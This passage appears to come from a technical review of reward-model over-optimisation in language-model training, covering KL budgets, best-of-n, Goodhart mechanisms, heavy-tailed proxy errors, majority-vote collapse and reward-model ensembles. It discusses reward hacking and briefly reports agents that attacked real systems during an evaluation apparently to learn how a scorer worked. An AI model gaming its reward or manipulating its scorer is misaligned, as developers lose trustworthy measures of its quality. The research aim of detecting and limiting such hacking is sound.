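Best-of-n was close to the limit at every KL, while PPO and GRPO remained well below it. PPO's maximum gain also depended heavily on its settings, ranging from 0.92 to 2.08 on safety and from 0.01 to 0.21 on summarisation. The two best PPO runs on summarisation were so noisy that the researchers left them out of their main comparison. The best remaining run reached 0.187, or 48% of the limit.

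The agreement at the largest KL values is partly a result of the method, because at the smallest λ nearly all the weight falls on the highest-scoring of 10,000 responses, which is also the response that best-of-10,000 returns. The agreement at smaller KL is more informative, and simple calculations for normally distributed rewards support it. With σ = 1, the limit is √(2K), and the gain from best-of-n is the expected maximum of n normal draws.

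| n | KL (nats) | Limit | Best-of-n gain | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 91% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 1.54 | 92% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 | 94% |

Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, for rewards that never tie, best-of-n and the optimal policy coincide exactly when the base model's rewards have a fixed maximum and probabilities that decrease exponentially below it. Rewards with a long lower tail are closer to this shape than normally distributed rewards are. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses a small variation on best-of-n that draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution, and finds that its KL is within 0.007 nats of the optimal policy's.

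Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that PPO and GRPO have a structural limitation, but their experiment doesn't establish this because the comparison favours methods that search separately for each prompt. The limit and best-of-n both use thousands of scored responses to each prompt, whereas a trained network must answer in one attempt with the same parameters for all prompts. The KL penalty may also contribute to the gap, since GRPO's usual penalty uses the opposite direction of KL and so has a different optimum.

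A method that reaches a higher share of the limit gains more proxy reward from each nat, but it may also exploit the proxy's errors more efficiently, so the resulting model isn't necessarily better. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the less efficient PPO runs eventually reached the higher peak in gold reward.

A developer can measure how far a trained policy is from its theoretical target. Dandapanthula and colleagues show that the policy's penalised objective falls short of the best possible value by λ × KL(policy, target). That best value is λ log Z, which the developer can estimate from base-model samples. For example, if base-model rewards are normal with mean 0 and σ = 1, and λ = 0.5, the best value is 1.0. A run with a mean proxy reward of 1.2 at 1 nat from the base model has an objective of 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. The shortfall is 0.3, so the policy is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 nats from its target.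 When this distance is large, a gold forecast made for the target may not describe the trained policy.

### How the amount of preference data limits the gain

So far the proxy has been fixed. Aouad and colleagues ask how much a policy can gain from a proxy trained on M comparisons. In their theoretical model, the gold rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. They prove that

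gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K is the square-root bound from before. The part with M comes from counting the responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the average. The policy therefore cannot do better, on average, than picking the best of about 2pM normal draws, and the expected maximum grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

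Conversely, they construct a set of comparisons and a proxy for which the optimised policy gains close to

σ√(2 × min{K, log(p√(2M))})

when both K and the logarithm are large. If p stays fixed while M grows, the two expressions eventually differ by a factor of √2. Up to constants, the gain is then of order √min(log M, K), and the divergence budget should grow in proportion to log M. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, while a larger one goes beyond what the data can support.

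The formulas don't give a usable budget in nats, partly because nobody knows p. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the logarithm is 13.3 in the upper limit and 6.7 in the lower one. With p = 0.01, they are 8.7 and 2.0. The formulas are more useful for adjusting a budget that already works. Ten times as much data would justify raising the budget by 1.2 to 2.3 nats, or using roughly 3 to 10 times as many samples for best-of-n.

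### Testing the data law

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The base model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They created 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of user conversations, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they measured gold reward on 128 other prompts using best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, a divergence of about 8.0 nats. They also calculated the exponential tilt by reweighting the same responses. They took the highest point on each gold-reward curve as the maximum gain for that M.

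They then fitted the maximum gain with a + b × f(M) at ten values of M between 600 and 300,000. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in maximum gain, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. With noisy labels, which reversed about a third of the preferences, √log M explained 95% to 96% of the variation for the two smaller proxies.

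So the gain clearly grows much more slowly than the amount of data, but the exact form is less certain. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted slightly worse than √log M with noiseless labels and slightly better with noisy labels, but neither difference was statistically significant. For the two larger proxies, √log M fitted significantly better with noiseless labels.

The two forms, √log M and log M, are hard to distinguish between 600 and 300,000 comparisons because they are almost linear in each other over that range. They differ more when extrapolated. If both fit the gains at the two ends of the range, increasing M another hundredfold, to 30 million comparisons, would add 59% of the earlier improvement under √log M and 74% under log M.

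Suppose M increases from 600 to 300,000, which means collecting 500 times as much data. Log M rises from 6.4 to 12.6, so √log M rises from 2.53 to 3.55, a factor of only 1.4. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, it would increase by 40%. However, the fitted curves include a constant a, so the measured gain need not increase by this factor. The factor also depends on p, which is unknown. With p = 0.01, √log(pM) would rise by a factor of 2.1.

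The experiment also did not test the budget rule. Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the gold peak, but not the KL at which it occurs. If the peak for a large dataset lay beyond 8.0 nats, their range of n would not have reached it. Because they trained no policies, it is unknown whether PPO or GRPO would follow the same law.

In this experiment, the datasets with more comparisons also had more prompts. The smallest had two prompts and the largest had 1,000, with 300 pairs per prompt. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts, and a developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less.

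The theory does not explain why the gold reward falls. Its proxy is the expected gold reward given the comparison data, so the policy's average proxy reward always equals its average gold reward. Once the policy has used all the information in the data, further optimisation leaves the gold reward unchanged, and the theoretical curve stays flat. Real reward models assign confident scores to responses about which they have little information, which can make the gold reward fall. The law limits the height of the gold peak, but not how steeply the gold reward falls after it.

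### Turning a forecast into a budget

A KL budget and a KL penalty λ lead to the same family of ideal policies. If a developer limits the KL to K nats, the policy with the highest expected proxy reward is again an exponential tilt of the base model, with λ chosen so that the KL equals the limit, as *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) also shows. The forecast from base-model samples therefore gives both the KL at which gold reward should peak and the λ that produces that KL.

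Gold scores for every sample can be expensive. Aouad and colleagues' evaluation needed more than a million, which a gold model can provide but human judges can't. A cheaper method is to score all the samples with the proxy only, then draw a few hundred responses at random using the weights for a given λ. These responses approximate the output of the optimised policy, so people can compare them with ordinary base-model responses to the same prompts. Repeating this for four or five values of λ gives a rough gold curve from one or two thousand human judgements.

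Setting the budget below the forecast peak is sensible. Under the square-root limit, half the KL still allows 71% of the gain, and a quarter allows 50%. Near the flat top of the gold curve, stopping early reduces the gain even less. The forecast peak may also be at too high a KL if the sample missed some of the proxy's errors.

If gold reward is still rising where the effective sample size becomes too small, the forecast does not show a peak. The developer can then use the divergence at that point as a provisional budget. After training to that point, the developer can draw new responses from the trained policy and extend the forecast by weighting each one in proportion to base(y) × exp(proxy(y)/λ) / policy(y). The new sample contains more of the high-scoring responses that were rare before, including some that the proxy overrates.

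A budget on the average KL can let some prompts diverge much more than others. If λ is the same for every prompt and the proxy rewards are normally distributed, a prompt's KL is proportional to the variance of its proxy rewards. At λ = 2, a prompt with a standard deviation of 1 has a KL of 0.125 nats, and one with a standard deviation of 3 has a KL of 1.125 nats. If the proxy's scores vary widely on some prompts because they are inaccurate, those prompts may use most of the budget. Plotting the forecast KL and gold gain for each prompt would show this before training.

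For PPO or GRPO, the forecast KL is only a starting point. Gold reward curves differ less between methods when plotted against proxy reward than against KL, so the proxy reward at the forecast peak is a useful second threshold. A run that reaches it is due for a check of its gold reward, even if most of its KL budget remains.

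## When the predictions fail

The forecasts so far assume that the proxy's errors on future responses will resemble those already measured. How safe that assumption is depends on why the proxy and gold rewards diverge. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which Gao and colleagues apply to reward models.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example with a reward model | Effect on gold reward |
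|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy reward also selects for noise | Scores depend partly on features that vary at random | Rises more slowly than the proxy |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches responses where the old relationship no longer holds | Longer answers were better in the training data, but the policy's answers become too long | Can fall |
| Causal | Raising a feature that goes with quality doesn't raise quality | Informative answers tend to be long, so the policy adds length without information | Rises more slowly than the proxy |
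| Adversarial | An agent with other goals exploits the measure | The policy actively manipulates the reward model | Unknown, and the fitted laws may break down |

Gao and colleagues expect the extremal mechanism to explain most of the decline in their gold curves, but they did not test this separately.

### Why normal noise cannot cause a decline

Suppose that the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed. Among responses with a given proxy reward, the expected gold reward is then

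mean gold + s × (proxy − mean proxy), with s = Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance under the base model. This is an ordinary regression line, whose slope is the covariance of the two rewards divided by the variance of the proxy. Because the error is independent, the covariance is just Var(gold), and the proxy's variance is the sum of the other two. If the error has half the variance of the gold reward, s is 2/3, so a rise of 3 in proxy reward brings a rise of 2 in gold reward.

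The slope s is positive and does not change with optimisation, so more proxy reward always brings more gold reward. Gao and colleagues prove that nearly the same formula holds even if the error is not normal, provided it stays within a narrow range. Their measured gold curves do fall, so the error either has some other distribution or depends on the gold reward.

A simple test is to estimate the slope s by regressing gold scores on proxy scores for base-model responses, then compare it with the ratio of gold gain to proxy gain at each stage of optimisation. In the earlier example with ten sampled responses, s is 0.44 under the base model. The ratio is 0.27 at λ = 2, 0.09 at λ = 1 and −0.22 at λ = 0.5. It is already well below s at λ = 2, while the gold reward is still above its starting value.

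Assuming that the error is independent of the gold reward is a strong assumption, even without normality. The exact solution of the penalised objective multiplies each response's probability by exp(gold/λ) × exp(error/λ), up to a constant. Under independence, the second factor doesn't change the mean gold reward, so the policy has the same mean gold reward as one optimised directly for the gold reward with the same λ. The error only adds to the policy's KL. This holds for any independent error as long as the mean of exp(error/λ) is finite.

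Predictions for best-of-n sampling can fail when the proxy reward has a rare bug. Suppose gold rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy equals the gold reward except that a bug adds 100 to one response in 1,000, whatever its quality. The mean gold reward reaches 2.27 at n = 100, then falls to 1.37 at n = 1,000 and 0.89 at n = 3,000. It recovers to about 1.5 by n = 10,000, because a batch then contains around ten responses with the bug and best-of-n selects the best of them. A curve fitted up to n = 100 would predict neither the fall nor the recovery.

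Even so, proxy errors that are independent of quality cannot bring the gold reward below the base model's under either method. If two responses have the same error, the one with the higher gold reward also has the higher proxy reward, so the method favours it at least as much. So a best-of-n policy that is worse than its base model is evidence that the proxy's errors depend on quality. The base model is also a more meaningful comparison than the peak. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) argues, about far more advanced AI agents, that comparing performance with the optimum cannot separate beneficial outcomes from harmful ones.

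### Errors outside the training data

A reward model's errors can depend on quality when the model learns a relationship that holds only for the responses it has seen. Suppose the quality of an answer is x − 0.1x², where x is its length in hundreds of words, and the training data contain answers of up to 200 words. The best-fitting straight line over that range is about 0.07 + 0.8x. Its error there never exceeds 0.07, so the measured error on held-out answers of the same lengths would be close to zero.

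| Length in words | True quality | Predicted quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 1.67 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 4.07 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 8.07 |

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term model insufficiency for cases where the same relationship holds everywhere but the data cover too little of it to reveal its form. They distinguish it from a change of regime, in which the relationship is different outside the range of the data. For example, an instrument may under-report wind speeds above the limit it was designed for, and no number of readings below that limit will reveal the fault. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional and extremal mechanisms to interpolation and extrapolation respectively, and notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

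Weakening the KL penalty magnifies errors in the proxy reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that optimising for the proxy instead of the gold reward multiplies a response's relative probability by exp(error/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty. If the proxy overestimates a response's reward by 1, this factor is 7.4 at λ = 0.5 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1.

To check a forecast, a developer needs gold scores for responses with proxy rewards as high as those the final policy will reach. The developer can easily get such responses by taking the top ones from a large best-of-n sample. If the proxy's overestimate grows by more than one unit for each unit of proxy reward among these responses, gold reward is already falling as proxy reward rises.

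Gao and colleagues connect these mechanisms to their fitted laws. They attribute the difference between α and the slope of the proxy reward to noise, and β mostly to responses outside the training data. This leads to a prediction for reinforcement learning with fresh comparisons. If a developer divides a run of total distance d into k rounds and retrains the reward model before each, every round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and together they gain

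d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining over k rounds adds βd log k to the gain but leaves the α term unchanged, so on this interpretation it reduces the extrapolation problem but not the noise. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single run to d = 4 gains 1.23, while four rounds of d = 1 gain 4.00.

The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It also requires short rounds, since a round that goes far past its own peak can lose more than it gains. Wolf and colleagues' simulated rounds went far past the peak, and policies that continued from an over-optimised one did not recover.

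### Heavy-tailed errors

Extreme errors in the proxy reward can make KL divergence from the base model uninformative about over-optimisation. A reward is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, but normal distributions are not. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, some policies have an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the gold reward is light-tailed, these policies gain almost nothing in true quality.

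Their construction has three steps:

1. Choose a high threshold t.
2. Raise the total probability of responses with a proxy reward above t to c/t, where c is a constant, without changing their relative probabilities.
3. Reduce the probability of all other responses by a common factor.

Responses with rewards above the threshold t appear with probability c/t, so they add at least c to the mean reward. They contribute (c/t) × log((c/t)/p) to the KL, where p is their probability under the base model. For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL goes to zero as t rises.

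For example, suppose the base model's proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, and c = 10. The last column gives the largest gain in gold reward that the square-root bound allows when the gold reward is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1.

| Threshold t | Probability above t, base model | Probability above t, policy | KL (nats) | Proxy gain | Largest possible gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
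| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 14.9 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 15.0 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | 15.0 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15.0 | 0.02 |

A normally distributed reward with the same standard deviation would need 150 nats for a gain of 15. The gain can even grow without limit as the KL approaches zero. If the policy's reward exceeds the threshold t with probability 1/t^0.8 instead of 10/t, setting t to ten billion gives a gain of 150 at a KL of about half a millionth of a nat. Other measures of distance are much more sensitive to such changes. The chi-squared divergence, which some researchers propose as a penalty, is about 100,000 in the table's second row.

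The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy generates. One of Ziegler and colleagues' runs had two million episodes. A response with a one-in-a-million probability could plausibly appear in that many episodes, but one with a one-in-a-trillion probability almost certainly would not, unless training made it more likely through intermediate steps.

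When the proxy is heavy-tailed, the penalised objective has no optimum, because the average of exp(proxy/λ) is infinite. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the result would then depend on the details of training. They think proxy reward and KL are more likely to both grow than KL is to vanish, in which case true quality might also improve.

They are more pessimistic about a fixed limit on the KL divergence. A policy under such a limit can become more accurate, exploit errors more often or exploit more extreme errors. They argue that once the proxy reward is large, giving up quality to reach more extreme errors yields more proxy reward than exploiting errors less often. They consider this outcome likely but do not prove it.

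Heavy tails cause a similar problem for methods that select responses by their score. If the proxy is the sum of a gold reward and an independent heavy-tailed error, a very high proxy score most likely comes from one extreme error. Kwa and colleagues prove, under slightly stronger conditions, that the mean gold reward among responses above a proxy threshold returns to the base model's mean as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum and finds only a weak effect when the error is normal, but a negative correlation among the top scores when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

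A forecast from base-model samples is always finite, even when the true average of exp(proxy/λ) is infinite. A developer can check for this by estimating the logarithm of that average from 1,000 responses, then from 10,000 and 100,000. If the estimate keeps rising, either the tail is heavy or λ is too small for the sample, and the forecast is unreliable in both cases.

### Tails of real reward models

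Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models: a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia, and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal. Starling's were ambiguous, with an outlier in one plot that could indicate a heavy tail. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, which are closer to what a real base model produces. These scores looked roughly normal.

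Since random samples rarely contain extreme values, the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they reported had a reward of 2.24, while Llama's own texts averaged −0.33. Its log-probability under Llama was −1,340, or about −10 per token. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise sampled from Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, but its mean reward would be only 0.026 higher. With the same KL divergence, best-of-n could select from about 1.7 million responses.

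These results are reassuring about one kind of failure, but they leave gaps. As with the forecasts, 16,000 samples would probably miss an error that occurs once in 100,000 responses. The search maximised reward without regard to KL, so it could have missed fluent texts that score slightly lower but are far more probable. Light-tailed proxy rewards suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are also light-tailed. A model with a limited response length has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, but it matters whether they behave that way over the range that optimisation can reach.

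A proof by Kwa and colleagues also appears to conflict with Gao and colleagues' results. It shows that if the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded, light-tailed gold reward, the optimal policy's gold reward grows without limit as λ approaches zero, yet Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that real errors depend on the gold reward. Alternatively, they say, a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors that the open ones lack.

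If dependence is the reason, checking the tails cannot show that a proxy is safe. Nor is it enough for the proxy to be right on average at every level of quality. In a counterexample that Kwa and colleagues give, gold rewards are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for gold rewards outside the range from −1 to 1. Inside it, the error is normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 2. All the distributions are light-tailed, but the highest proxy rewards come almost entirely from ordinary responses with large errors. As the selection threshold rises, the mean gold reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the threshold favours responses at the top of the noisy range.)

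### Collapse at a small KL

A policy can also collapse at a small measured KL when its errors are common. Some developers train models on mathematics problems without knowing the correct answers. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a solution earns a reward if its final answer is the most common one. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this majority-vote reward on three open models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using 7,500 problems.

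Accuracy often improved at first and then fell sharply. The final answers became less varied until the model gave the same answer to whole batches of different problems. Repeating one answer maximises the reward because the vote is unanimous when every solution ends in the same number. When the researchers extended training to ten passes through the data, accuracy fell almost to zero while the overall KL stayed low.

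The KL stayed low because the change was concentrated in very few tokens. It rose sharply on the answer tokens but much more slowly on the reasoning before them. If the policy always ends a 500-token solution with a wrong answer that the base model gives once in 10,000 attempts, this adds only 0.018 nats to the average KL per token.

An intervention supports this explanation. When Ye and colleagues blocked the answer tokens from contributing to the parameter updates, training remained stable, and accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained with the correct answers. Removing the block brought the collapse back. Training was also stable when the answer tokens contributed at 25% of their normal weight, but accuracy declined gradually at 50% and collapsed quickly at 75%. Starting from a stronger model with 14 billion parameters prevented the immediate collapse but not a later decline.

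Another reason a forecast from base-model samples would have missed this collapse is that it assumes each response's proxy reward stays fixed during training. This is false for majority votes and for any other reward calculated from the policy's own outputs. Under the base model, an answer unrelated to the problem wins few votes, so its proxy reward starts low and rises only as the policy gives that answer more often.

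Some collapses have a large KL. When Ye and colleagues rewarded the model for its own confidence instead, it began to repeat itself with excessive confidence and the KL spiked. A limit on the average KL might therefore have caught that failure but not the majority-vote one. Measuring the KL separately for answers and reasoning would have revealed both.

### Abrupt changes as models become more capable

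Behaviour can change abruptly even when optimisation proceeds smoothly. In the stylised model from Dandapanthula and colleagues, if bad outputs are one in a million under the base model and have a proxy reward of 1, their share rises to 1% at λ = 0.108, 50% at λ = 0.072 and 99% at λ = 0.054. Halving λ from 0.108 to 0.054 therefore takes the policy from almost always good to almost always bad. Before λ reaches 0.108, the gold reward falls by only 0.01, which would be easy to mistake for noise.

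Greater capability can have a similar effect. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four reinforcement-learning environments with faulty rewards. They varied the agents' capability through model size, training time, the precision of the available actions and the amount of noise in the observations. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively at a certain capability threshold, and its true reward dropped sharply.

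These results call for caution about Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly affected the KL at which gold reward peaked, because both of their policies could have been below such a threshold. Pan and colleagues' environments differ greatly from current language models, so they do not show whether a given task has a threshold or where it would be. But a curve fitted below a threshold contains no information about it, so a developer who switches to a more capable policy needs to measure at least a few new gold scores before reusing an old divergence budget.

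A policy that deliberately manipulated its reward model would be a more serious problem. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that their laws would break down abruptly in that case. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face's real systems seemed to have done so mainly to learn how a scorer worked. The attack happened during an evaluation, so it provides no training curve.

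*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which an AI system pursuing a fixed consequentialist objective in a complex environment provably leads to catastrophe once it is capable enough. A consequentialist objective is one that depends on the outcomes of the system's actions. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, so the danger comes from competence rather than mistakes. Limiting capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and also produces valuable results.

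This resembles a gold curve that rises and then falls, with capability in place of distance from the base model. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that current industrial development produces. However, a proof that catastrophe follows at sufficiently high capability doesn't locate the turning point for a particular language model, and capability, unlike divergence, is not measured in nats. Their argument is a reason not to assume that a divergence budget will remain safe as models improve, but it can't be used to calculate a new budget.

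## How to choose a restraint

The simplest restraints stop optimisation near the KL divergence at which gold reward is expected to peak. If quality at that peak is too low, the developer has to improve the proxy, collect new labels or change what the training objective penalises instead.

### KL penalty or early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using several strengths of KL penalty. The gold reward at a given KL was about the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller KL, so it had the same effect on gold reward as stopping an unpenalised run early.

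The penalty increased the proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably increase the gold reward. Because this widened the gap between the two rewards, the researchers left the penalty out of their other runs. PPO also limits each update relative to a recent policy instead of the base model, and this limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty. The researchers do not know why, and they warn that these results could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

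Early stopping is easier to tune than a KL penalty. One run with saved checkpoints traces the whole gold curve, whereas each penalty coefficient λ needs its own run, and a suitable λ depends on the scale of the proxy's scores. But with early stopping, the KL is still growing when the run ends. If it grows with the square of the number of steps, a policy at 8 nats after 2,000 steps will be at 8.8 nats after 100 more. With a penalty, the KL eventually levels off, so the exact stopping time matters less. A developer can also combine the two by using a weak penalty and stopping at the divergence budget.

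Including a KL penalty does not by itself prevent over-optimisation. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained roughly to convergence at each penalty strength λ, because a checkpoint from the middle of a run may not have the highest reward possible at its KL. With weak penalties, the score from a larger reward model often fell even as the penalised objective improved.

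A strong KL penalty can prevent over-optimisation, but it can also lower final performance. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues needed a coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation with a single reward model, and this made final performance significantly worse. The result is compatible with the early-stopping interpretation, since a penalty strong enough to prevent any decline may stop the policy before it reaches its peak performance.

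Neither result shows that a KL penalty raises the gold curve. A penalty or a stopping rule determines where on the curve the policy ends up, and a better proxy can raise the curve.

### Ensembles of reward models

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold peak in Gao and colleagues' experiments. An ensemble is an alternative that takes less compute than pretraining a larger model. The developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and combines their scores. Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining them: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies all three to invented scores from five models.

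| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.5, 1.4, 1.6, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 4.0, 1.0, 0.8, 1.2, 1.0 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Bad, overrated by all models | 4.0, 3.8, 4.1, 3.9, 4.2 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.99 |

The mean still ranks the second response above the good one, but the two conservative methods correct this error. None of the methods helps with the third response, because the models all give it similar scores.

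Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five proxies, mostly with 44 million parameters each. In best-of-n, the ensembles improved final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single proxy, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Gold reward did not decline with the conservative methods up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, but averaging the proxies' rewards did lead to a decline when the labels were noisy.

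The conservative methods did not fully prevent a decline under PPO on their own, but they did when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. This was a twentieth of the penalty a single proxy required, and it caused no notable loss of performance. The methods also helped when the proxies were nearly as large as the policy. Their main drawback is that every response needs five scores instead of one.

Each reward model's scores for a prompt include an arbitrary constant, which can distort the combined score. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 3 points too low, the minimum will nearly always come from that model, and the ensemble will behave like a single proxy. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

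### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic about ensembles, using comparisons labelled by people instead of a gold model. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. The 25 reward models for each task and size had almost the same held-out accuracy. For summarisation at the largest size, the average was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

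On summarisation and dialogue, two reward models with different pretraining picked different responses from the same 16 more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining agreed more often, but they also overrated one another's top choices. An ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning is therefore less varied than the number of members suggests.

The best-of-n summarisation results reflect this. Single 3-billion-parameter reward models selected summaries that beat the base model's 85.3% of the time on average. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble of these models with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. The larger reward model that judged these comparisons was trained on the same human data, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. When the researchers had a separate language model judge the reinforcement learning results, they found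 more over-optimisation.

Some failures persisted even when the ensemble members were pretrained separately. In the dialogue task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source. When factual consistency was rewarded, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same way.

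A theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues explains when averaging should work. Suppose that m reward models are independent draws from some training process, that all rewards are bounded, and that each model's score for every response is correct on average over that process. Then, as m grows, the gold reward from optimising their mean approaches the gold reward from optimising the gold reward itself, at a rate of 1/√m. (The paper writes n for the number of models, hence its rate of n^(−1/2).)

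The proof uses the earlier bound on the loss from using a proxy, which is proportional to the root-mean-square error. Averaging m independent, unbiased errors divides that error by √m, so averaging four models halves the bound. In the earlier example, the bound was 5.5 at λ = 0.5, and reducing the bound to 0.5 would take about 120 models.

The assumption of independence matters even more. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of c, averaging m models multiplies the root-mean-square error by

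√(c + (1 − c)/m)

Averaging five equally noisy reward models reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.45 times that of a single model if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 0.77 times if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, even infinitely many models would only reduce it to 0.71 times. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not cover systematic bias. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, label noise may have caused the five proxies to share errors, since they all learned from the same wrong labels.

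An ensemble needs less memory when its members share parameters. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared three scoring heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter model with three separate models. The shared version also reduced over-optimisation relative to standard PPO. Another option is to give each member its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable parameters added to a shared model. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), earlier work found adapters more effective against reward hacking than separate heads. With either option, Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that members with the same pretrained model will share many of its errors.

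### Fresh labels

New comparisons can correct errors that every member of an ensemble shares, if the labellers recognise those errors. In Gao and colleagues' formula, k rounds of labelling and retraining gain βd log k more than a single run, assuming that α and β stay constant and that the distances covered in each round sum to d.

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and a total distance of d = 4, the formula gives these gains:

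| Rounds | KL per round (nats) | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.61 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 5.39 |

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 1.39, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from four to eight, although every round needs its own labels. With these coefficients, the underlying law fails below about 0.2 nats, so the formula cannot hold for more than about nine rounds here.

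Wolf and colleagues' simulation of four rounds supports collecting fresh labels but does not test the formula, because the best policies restarted from the base model each time, so the distances did not accumulate across rounds. It is more useful for deciding how to use the labels, which came from comparisons on 1,000 instructions per round. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but training the reward model took more compute each round. Keeping the dataset at a constant size by sampling from all rounds was only slightly better than using the latest comparisons alone.

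Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old reward models instead of the old data. With 70-million-parameter proxies, neither averaging the scores of the models from all rounds nor averaging their parameters did much better than using only the latest model. With 160-million-parameter proxies, by the fourth round, taking the mean or the minimum of the scores worked almost as well as pooling the data, but the developer must run several reward models during training.

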